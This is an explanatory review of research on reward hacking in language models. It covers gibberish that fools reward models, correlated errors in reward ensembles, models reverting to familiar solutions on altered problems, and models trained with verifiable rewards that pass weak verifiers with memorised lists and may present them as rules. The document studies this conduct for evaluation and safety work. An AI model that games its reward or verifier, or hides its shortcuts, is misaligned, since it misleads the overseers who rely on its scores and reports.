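A reward model that gives most unfamiliar answers low scores may still be unsafe to optimise against. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an automated search found meaningless text that two recent reward models scored above carefully written answers. One of these models, based on Llama, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models judge answers.

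For each of 100 prompts, Zhang and colleagues compared the gibberish's score with the score of GPT-5's answer. They ran two versions of the search against each reward model. "Beat GPT-5" is the percentage of individual texts that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama reward model, mean score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen reward model, mean score | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
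| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The high-scoring texts consisted of repeated fragments of code, punctuation and words from several languages. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama reward model gave one such text a score of 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

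The random tokens were just as meaningless but scored very low, so unfamiliarity alone didn't produce high scores. The reward models seem to have given nonsense low scores by default, with rare exceptions that only a search for high scores was likely to find. A developer who tested them on thousands of random texts might well have concluded that they handled gibberish correctly.

The search was designed to find such text. An ordinary language model starts by writing readable answers, and a KL penalty usually keeps it close to them, so it would be unlikely to produce these exact patterns, though it could more easily learn padding and flattery. Still, the result shows that a high rank on a benchmark of ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a reward model will behave under strong optimisation.

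### Why ensembles share mistakes

A common defence is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. If one member overvalues an answer and the others don't, the average is closer to the truth than that member's score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this approach by proving that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's answers, improvements in its score carry over to true quality. It also calculates how quickly averaging closes the gap between the reward models' scores and the true reward.

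How much averaging helps depends on whether the members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for J members whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the ensemble's error is

σ² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and four members cut the variance to a quarter. If the errors are identical, ρ is 1, and averaging changes nothing. In between, the ensemble is worth

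J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. When Afrin and Shihab measured this for four reward models, the answer was about 1.5. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Adding more members with the same correlation would never make the ensemble worth more than 1.8 independent ones.

Searching among more answers makes the remaining error matter more. If the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K answers and its errors have no heavy tails, the average amount by which the winning score overstates quality is at most

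√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's error, leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. For 32 answers, this limit is 2.6σ with a single reward model, 2.1σ with four that are worth 1.5, and 1.3σ with four independent ones.

Reward models share errors because they often have similar training data, similar designs or the same pretrained model underneath. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles work better when their members differ before reward-model training, but that every member still makes some of the same mistakes. Ensembles that use less compute may have members that differ less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design in which the members share one large network and differ only in a small final layer. It cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small additions inside the network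 worked better against reward hacking.

Disagreement between an ensemble's reward models is an unreliable warning sign. Suppose four reward models all add 2 points to answers that cite a study, whether or not the study exists. Their scores are the same as if citing any study really made an answer 2 points better. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the models' scores can reveal an error they all share. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence, such as human checks or a verifier, though verifiers also have faults.

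Experiments show a modest benefit from ensembles. Afrin and Shihab had reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. An ensemble of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its chosen answers by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a simple average. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3 per cent of the time, so the gain could be quite different with a stronger model.

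*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble as the reward in training. Four language models from different families, including the one being trained, judged each solution to a GSM8K problem, and the reward was based on the probability they gave to the word "Yes". Accuracy improved at first but later declined while the ensemble's reward continued to rise, as had happened with a single judge. Using judges from different families evidently did not remove all their shared errors.

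*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a whole set of plausible reward functions instead of averaging a few. Each function must correlate sufficiently with the true reward, and using the whole set protects against more kinds of mistake than a small ensemble can. But the method assumes how closely the available reward follows the true one, and a reward model's scores on familiar answers may not show how well that assumption holds after training changes the answers.

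## Tests with altered versions of familiar problems

A language model can also revert to a familiar pattern when the prompt looks familiar. If someone changes one condition in a well-known problem so that the usual solution no longer works, a model that relies on that solution will probably give it anyway. Researchers use perturbation tests, which make changes of this kind, to find out whether a model has solved the altered problem or the original one.

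### What a drop in accuracy can show

The basic measure is the model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the altered ones. If a model solves 80 of 100 originals and 70 of the altered versions, it may have failed the altered versions of 10 problems it had solved and made no new gains, which would suggest that familiarity helped. But it may also have failed 25 that it had solved in their original form and solved 15 that it had failed, in which case much of the change is probably instability. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by comparing each problem with its own altered version. GSM-Symbolic, an older test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, generated such versions by putting new names and numbers into templates for short arithmetic problems.

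A drop in accuracy on altered problems doesn't by itself show why the change mattered. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one letter in a tenth of the words in each prompt. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent, and from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent with extended reasoning switched on. In smaller open models, the researchers traced the drop to typos that broke familiar words into unusual tokens. A typo doesn't change the problem to be solved, so these drops are no evidence that the models were recalling the solution to a different problem.

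The wrong answers are often more informative than the drop in accuracy. If a model gives the original answer to an altered problem, it has probably followed the original solution. The evidence is strongest when the change makes the problem easier, because added difficulty can't explain the failure. Even so, the test doesn't show whether the model learned to do this from pretraining, finetuning or reward.

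### Three ants on a triangle

In a well-known puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The question is how likely it is that any two collide head-on. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely combinations of directions. The ants avoid each other only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, so the answer is

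1 − 2/8 = 3/4

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle to say that "all the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction". Ants that all walk clockwise never meet head-on, so the correct answer is now 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models each worked through the eight combinations of directions and answered 3/4. One wrote that it was reading the altered phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

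A careful person might also take the phrase for a slip, since picking at random implies a choice. A second puzzle is less open to this objection. A condemned man must choose between a room on fire, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions. In the traditional version, the lions have not eaten for years, so they are dead and their room is safe. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed this to three days. One model still chose the lions and justified the old answer with a false claim that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

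The full set has 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the altered versions, human graders scored OpenAI's o3 at 59.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4 per cent and GPT-4o at 29.5 per cent. The researchers also gave five smaller open models a prompt that forbade memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations and told the model to read the problem twice. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, so the models could solve at least some of the puzzles they had failed.

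### How ReasoningTrap works

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems. GPT-4o mini wrote five unusual variations on each of 90 AIME problems and 130 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. A stronger model, o4-mini, then solved each variation and checked that it was valid, solvable and different enough from the original. Only 34 of the 450 AIME variations and 50 of the 650 MATH-500 variations passed both this check and a review by a person with mathematical training.

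In one of their examples, two runners, Zou and Chou, run six races. Zou wins the first, and the winner of each race has a two-thirds chance of winning the next. The probability that Zou wins exactly five is 16/81. In the variation they run only one race, which Zou wins, so the probability that he wins exactly one race is 1.

The other 80 items are classic puzzles with a premise changed or removed to make them trivial. In one, the task is to measure 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons, and the answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug. These items cover only ten kinds of puzzle, so they amount to fewer than 80 independent tests.

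Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models went wrong:

- Interpretation overload: the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may drift from one to another.
- Input distrust: the model decides that a condition is a typo or a translation error. One prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a reference to the puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
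- Partial instruction attention: the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

Another item alters the puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month. In the altered version the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the pair as temporarily infertile and produced the usual sequence. A non-reasoning model handled the same condition correctly.

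When a prompt differs from a famous problem by one word, the user may well have made a mistake, and Jang and colleagues accept that assuming so is not inherently wrong. Still, a model would serve most users better by pointing out the difference and answering both versions than by silently solving the famous problem.

### Reasoning models and their base counterparts

Several models let users switch extended reasoning on or off, which gives the cleanest comparison. The table shows accuracy with reasoning off, then on.

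| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |

Accuracy was lower with reasoning on in every case, although Gemini's puzzle score hardly changed and several of the other differences are small for such short tests. The two Qwen3 models lost far more accuracy than the others. The effect of extended reasoning therefore varies between models, and probably depends a good deal on the developer's training.

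Jang and colleagues prefer a different measure, which counts only responses that seem to have noticed the altered condition:

adjusted accuracy = (responses that noticed it and were right) / (responses that noticed it)

The adjusted measure is meant to separate models that misread a problem from those that understood it and then ignored the condition. But GPT-4o mini judged whether a model had noticed the condition by checking whether the first 15 paragraphs of its response contained steps similar to the correct solution. A short response might fit entirely within those paragraphs, including its final answer. The adjusted measure may therefore favour models that write less, so plain accuracy is the safer comparison.

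Jang and colleagues found that cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6 to 51.5 per cent but lowered its accuracy on the original ones from 72.8 to 28.7 per cent. They also tested three added hints. The best one, that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions, raised altered AIME accuracy to 42.7 per cent without hurting the original score. More reasoning helped o4-mini, whose accuracy on the altered MATH-500 problems rose from 26.5 per cent at low effort to 38.5 per cent at high effort.

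The puzzle results in *PHANTOM RECALL* suggest the opposite. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 failed. The comparison is between two different models, rather than one model with and without reasoning, so o3's advantage may have come from other improvements.

### When the familiar solution takes over

To follow the drift inside a response, Jang and colleagues split the reasoning into paragraphs and compared the embedding of each with two reference solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution:

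C = (1/p) Σᵢ 1[sim(rᵢ, original) > sim(rᵢ, altered)]

Here p is the number of paragraphs, rᵢ is paragraph i, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The expression 1[…] is 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. If 9 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 45 per cent.

Adjusted accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40 per cent, then fell sharply. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs tended to be more contaminated than earlier ones. A model can apparently work on the familiar problem for a while and still recover, but it seldom recovers once much of its reasoning follows the old solution.

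The 40 per cent figure is a correlation. A response that reaches the old answer by the old method will resemble the old solution, so the ratio partly describes the error instead of explaining it. The measure also treats a paragraph that is slightly closer to the original solution the same as one that copies it, and using a different embedding model could shift the threshold. A stronger test would insert paragraphs of the familiar solution into a response and check whether the model still recovered.

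### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

According to a heading on the project page for *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, various reinforcement learning objectives worsen the effect. In the paper, Jang and colleagues write only that current methods "may exacerbate" it. The next table shows the adjusted accuracy they report, with margins of error, for Qwen2.5-7B and five models that other groups trained with different methods.

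| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 ± 8.1% | 55.6 ± 6.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 47.5 ± 7.4% | 50.9 ± 6.2% |
| Satori-7B | 53.3 ± 3.0% | 49.5 ± 6.2% |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 49.9 ± 7.1% | 37.3 ± 5.1% |
| RM-R1 | 54.8 ± 6.9% | 36.8 ± 4.4% |
| Eurus-PRIME | 59.2 ± 8.2% | 57.3 ± 6.5% |

All five models scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, but their margins of error all overlap with that model's. On MATH-500, two scored clearly lower than Qwen2.5-7B and Eurus-PRIME scored slightly higher. The result is even weaker when measured by plain accuracy, because both Open-Reasoner-Zero and Eurus-PRIME beat Qwen2.5-7B on the altered MATH-500 problems. A 32-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero also beat its base model on the altered AIME problems, scoring 48.9 per cent against 45.8 per cent.

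Unlike Kang and colleagues' experiments with abstention, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the models also differ in training data and other details. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish which part of reinforcement learning might be responsible. ReasoningTrap provides good evidence that some models revert to familiar solutions, but very little evidence that reward influenced this tendency.

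### Real and fictitious documents

An altered puzzle keeps wording that recalls the original. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) instead kept the reasoning the same and removed the familiar content. They wrote 12 questions about each of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers.

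Rules kept each new version coherent. If an article reported 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order, and no one could live to an impossible age, such as 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people checked it over about 200 hours, correcting or rewriting almost half of the questions and answers.

Tighidet and colleagues report three measures:

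- The gap is accuracy on the real documents minus accuracy on the fictitious ones.
- The error ratio is the error rate on the fictitious documents divided by the error rate on the real ones.
- The shortcut rate is the share of wrong answers to fictitious questions that match the answer for the real document. It covers only questions whose correct answer changed.

| Model | Real | Fictitious | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Shortcut rate |
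|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 1.78 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 1.53 | 1.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 1.28 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 1.06 | 3.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine models tested, scored 95.67 per cent on real questions and 92.30 per cent on fictitious ones, a gap of 3.37 points. It made 7.70 errors per 100 fictitious questions and 4.33 per 100 real ones, or 1.78 times as many. This ratio makes a small gap look larger when a model makes few mistakes. For a model that was wrong on 30 per cent of the real questions, the same gap would give a ratio of only 1.11.

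The 3.37 points are also an average over quite different questions. Claude's accuracy fell by 7.8 points on reasoning questions whose answer changed with the replacements. It fell by 1.7 points on those whose answer stayed the same, and by 1.9 points on those that the document didn't contain enough information to answer. Neither of these smaller drops was statistically significant, although the surrounding names and numbers were just as unfamiliar.

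Memory could produce this pattern by helping with the real documents, without doing any harm on the fictitious ones. A model that misreads a date in an article about the Apollo programme may still answer correctly from memory, but it can't do so for a fictitious article. The gap would then reflect the loss of this help rather than the model reverting to a default response.

The low shortcut rates fit this explanation. Only about 2 per cent of Claude's relevant errors reproduced the real answer, so direct recall can't explain most of its mistakes. But a fully fictitious document contains little that could trigger recall of the real one, whereas the altered ant puzzle is worded almost exactly like the original.

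Results from partly altered documents support the idea that familiar cues matter. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered. If unfamiliarity alone caused the errors, fully fictitious documents should have been the hardest. A half-altered document contains new claims about familiar people and places, which may conflict with what the model learned in training.

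Extended reasoning did not remove the gap between real and fictitious questions. OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes out its reasoning, scored 15.0 points higher than the version that doesn't on real reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones, so its gap was slightly larger. GPT-OSS 20B had a gap of 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at both medium and high, but these differences were not significant.

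### Familiar symbols with new rules

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes familiar-looking calculations from GSM8K and applies one of nine new rules of arithmetic. Under one rule, the plus sign means multiplication, so 123 + 10 = 1,230. Another adds 5 to every result, making the answer 138. Others reverse the digits of each number or give the result in a different base. A program generates new questions for each test, so models can't have memorised them.

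Models could work out the rule from examples or read a description of it. With neither, they scored up to about 20 per cent, roughly the share of questions that ordinary arithmetic happens to answer correctly. Nothing told them that the rule had changed, so this isn't really a failure. GPT-5 scored 73.3 per cent with 8 examples and 87.2 per cent with 512. It scored 83.7 per cent with only the description, and 96.4 per cent with the description and 512 examples.

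O'Brien and colleagues found that models tended to revert to standard arithmetic when they saw only a few examples of an unfamiliar rule. With more examples, they tried to apply the rule but made new kinds of mistakes. Models could override their default answers with enough evidence, though weaker models needed more of it or never succeeded.

Specialised training seems to have strengthened this default in one case. With 64 examples, the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 34.7 per cent, but the version adapted for mathematics scored 20.4 per cent, barely above its score with no examples. The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of training on far more ordinary mathematics.

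Changed rules can also make a problem harder. *HardcoreLogic* contains over 5,000 puzzles from ten games such as Sudoku, altered by adding complexity, introducing uncommon elements or making the puzzle unsolvable. Reasoning models with top scores on existing benchmarks did significantly worse on these puzzles. Added complexity caused most of the difficulty, so the overall drop is a poor measure of reliance on familiar solutions. Models also struggled with small rule changes that did not necessarily make a puzzle harder, which is better evidence of that reliance.

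### Faulty questions and answer keys

An altered problem needs a new answer key, and a mistake in the key can look like a failure of the model's reasoning. The ReasoningTrap paper includes six sample altered maths problems, three of which have faulty keys.

One asks for every real x that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2

The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. A second asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9, six of which must be consecutive. The key gives 1/36. Using 1 to 6 as the consecutive digits gives

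(1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84

which is smaller. The third asks for the least value of a + b when b must be greater than 1. Since b can be as close to 1 as one likes but never equal to it, there is no least value, yet the key gives one.

Six samples can't establish the error rate for all 84 maths problems. But when the answer key wrongly includes −1, a model that correctly rejects it is marked wrong, and one that carelessly keeps it is marked right. Such errors could make careful reasoning models look worse than their base models. Mistakes are more likely in the altered versions because the originals have had years of public scrutiny, and this alone can lower scores on the altered problems. *MemoReason* is less vulnerable to this because its real and fictitious questions share a template, so many faults would affect both.

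In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that flawed questions can greatly distort scores. They found this when physicists re-examined six benchmarks, none of which was a perturbation test. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on four of them before and after the review. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory.

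| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

Some of the faults were in the automatic grading. PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the stored answer was written as √6P/18, an equal quantity. Other questions left out an assumption or had a wrong reference solution. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 apparent errors to the benchmark or the grader and the other 4 to the model.

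The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. On four of the six benchmarks, including PHYBench and HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and reviewers discard 20 of its 40 failures as flawed. Its score rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. If 10 of the questions it got right were flawed too, discarding all 30 would give 50 out of 70, or about 71 per cent.

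That bias can't explain increases this large. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 per cent on 56 questions once the physicists had derived their own reference solutions, before anyone repaired the questions' wording. A low score on a new or altered test is therefore weak evidence of brittle reasoning until someone has checked the questions the model failed, and preferably also those it passed.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

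Newer models do much better on some altered problems, though the tests differ too much to show a single trend. In MatheMagic, GPT-4o mini scored 76.9 per cent and GPT-5 scored 96.4 per cent when given the rule and 512 examples. *PHANTOM RECALL* tested models from May 2025 or earlier, and the best of them failed about 40 per cent of the altered puzzles.

More accurate models have not always had a smaller gap in accuracy between the two versions. In *MemoReason*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered far more fictitious questions correctly than Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, but Claude's gap was more than twice as large. A weak model may have a small gap simply because it does poorly on both versions.

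Stronger models have followed Claude Sonnet 4.6, which dates from February 2026. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored between 76 and 88 per cent on the corrected physics benchmarks, whose problems experts wrote from scratch. Those problems have no familiar counterparts, so the scores don't measure how much of the 3.37-point gap remains.

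## Correct answers reached by shortcuts

Altered problems expose a shortcut only when it leads to a wrong answer, but some shortcuts lead to the right one. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model by rewarding only the final answer. They identified six kinds of unsound reasoning behind its correct answers and used the 16/64 example to illustrate one of them.

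Language models can often reach correct answers to hard problems through unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders read solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems. The final answer was right in 117 cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 58. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and none had sound reasoning. Some solutions may have been marked unsound only because of gaps in the argument, so the figures don't show how many relied on a shortcut.

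### A rule and a list of trains

In some tasks, a program can detect the shortcut without reading the reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west.

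In one puzzle, a model is told to find a pattern in the trains' attributes that predicts which direction each train goes. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model could also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which fails the task because it only repeats the information in the puzzle. But a verifier will accept both answers if it checks only that every listed train gets the right direction, a method Helff and colleagues call extensional verification.

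Their alternative, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT), checks the same answer again after renaming the trains and cars. Train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, while colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, because t1 has a red car. The list fails, because it gives a direction for train0 and none for t1. If T is the original puzzle, Φ(T) the renamed one and H the model's answer, H is a shortcut when

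V(H, T) = 1 and V(H, Φ(T)) = 0

where V is 1 if the answer gives every train the right direction and 0 otherwise.

IPT has the model answer only once, before the renaming, so added difficulty can't explain a failure, as it could in a test with altered puzzles. IPT misses some shortcuts, though. For example, a model could describe each eastbound train by its particular combination of cars and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would still pass after the renaming, even though it only lists the eastbound trains.

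### Shortcuts by model, effort and difficulty

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of complexity. The table shows results for some of the models. "Genuine rules" is the share of the hardest 250 puzzles for which the model's answer still worked after renaming.

| Model | Genuine rules, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
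| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 84 comes from the text of the paper, while its detailed counts add up to 83.

Extensional verification would have greatly overstated some of these models' abilities. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano would have scored about 77 per cent instead of 3, and GPT-5-mini at high effort about 68 per cent instead of 44.

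GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, but it also found many more genuine rules. On the hardest puzzles, the share of shortcuts among answers that extensional verification would accept rose from about 24 per cent at medium effort to 35 per cent at high effort.

Across all models, Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 Nano produced most of the shortcuts in both groups, including 331 of the 458. Without it, the totals are about 3 and 127, so the increase doesn't depend on that one model.

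None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. They mark this classification as presumed for OpenAI's models, whose training the company has not described in enough detail to confirm it. Three of the other models, from the Ministral family, wrote valid logic in only 47 to 61 per cent of their answers, which left fewer chances for a shortcut to pass the first check.

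RLVR does not always lead to this shortcut. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 were trained with RLVR but never used the shortcut. OLMo 3.1, which had a longer period of RLVR, used it 13 times in 1,000 puzzles. This suggests that the amount of RLVR matters, though the effect is small.

GPT-5 once presented its list as if it were a rule, writing that a train goes east if it has one of several specific cars, identified by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 put the list into that form because it was prompted for a rule.

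### Changing only the verifier

To test whether the reward itself can cause this behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the train puzzles, using the same reinforcement learning procedure for about 500 steps. One copy's verifier checked answers only on the original puzzle, while the other's used the renamed version.

In the run with the extensional verifier, the researchers also measured the reward each answer would have earned after renaming. The two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run that rewarded answers only if they survived renaming, the two rewards stayed almost equal throughout.

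The runs differed only in the verifier, so they are good evidence that a faulty reward can teach a language model a shortcut. They support the reward claim more directly than the comparison of released models does. Helff and colleagues tested one small model on one kind of puzzle, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Solution hacking in science problems

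Physics and chemistry problems usually have no names that a program could swap to expose a shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead used other language models to judge the written solutions. It defines solution hacking as reaching the correct answer by replacing an essential step that the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that does not independently establish the answer. Depending on the problem, numerical search, guessing a formula and recalling a likely answer can all count as solution hacking.

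In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that this was 81 per cent thallium, and stopped. The answer was right, but the model never checked thallium carbonate (87 per cent) or thallium nitrate (77 per cent). By contrast, a solution to a similar problem first derived an equation for the metal's atomic mass from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out alternatives.

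For each solution i, let Cᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and Hᵢ be 1 if the judge finds a shortcut. Derivation-adjusted accuracy is

DAA = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ(1 − Hᵢ)

where N is the number of solutions. It is the share of problems that a model answers correctly without a detected shortcut. If a model gets 50 of 100 problems right and uses shortcuts for 10 of those, its accuracy is 50 per cent and its DAA is 40 per cent.

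The main test used contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert questions. The table gives results for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortcuts among correct answers | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
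| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have a higher DAA. Newer versions of a model often used fewer shortcuts. In a separate comparison of Claude Opus versions, the shortcut rate fell from 50.3 per cent in version 4.5 to 20.4 per cent in 4.7, but rose to 35.2 per cent in 4.8.

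Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The judge found them in 2.2 per cent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 per cent for contest problems and 37.4 per cent for HLE questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure how often correct answers came from shortcuts. Ren and colleagues also tested some weaker models only on the two harder sets. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the rates were 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 per cent.

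### What an instruction against shortcuts removed

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could solve problems without the shortcuts. Under their strictest instruction, the model had to choose a method before solving the problem, avoid searching and guessing, and mark every key step as derived or guessed. If any key step was a guess, the model had to say it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table shows results with the ordinary prompt, then with this instruction.

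| Problems | Accuracy | DAA | Declined with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging mathematics subset | 50.6% → 37.3% | 41.2% → 35.2% | 27.3% |
| All contest and HLE mathematics | 52.8% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 40.6% | 27.7% |
| Mathematics, physics and chemistry | 41.5% → 33.3% | 34.7% → 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had depended on shortcuts. The results for all mathematics problems support this well, since accuracy fell by 8.8 points while DAA fell by only 1.2. The evidence is weaker on the challenging subset, where accuracy fell by 13.3 points and 6.0 of those points were lost from correct answers without a detected shortcut. The instruction therefore seems to have stopped models from giving some answers they could derive properly.

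This drop in DAA varied a great deal between models. Across the three subjects, Claude Opus 4.7's DAA fell from 41.2 to 33.0 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 43.2 to 42.6 per cent. A milder instruction allowed a search when the problem needed one, as long as the model covered every possibility. It cut the shortcut rate across all models from 22.3 to 12.6 per cent and slightly raised DAA, from 34.7 to 35.1 per cent.

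On some contest problems, models derived more answers properly when shortcuts were discouraged. One instruction raised DAA on contest mathematics from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent. A shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model could not have solved the problem properly, since the shortcut may just have been easier.

### When a search is a proof

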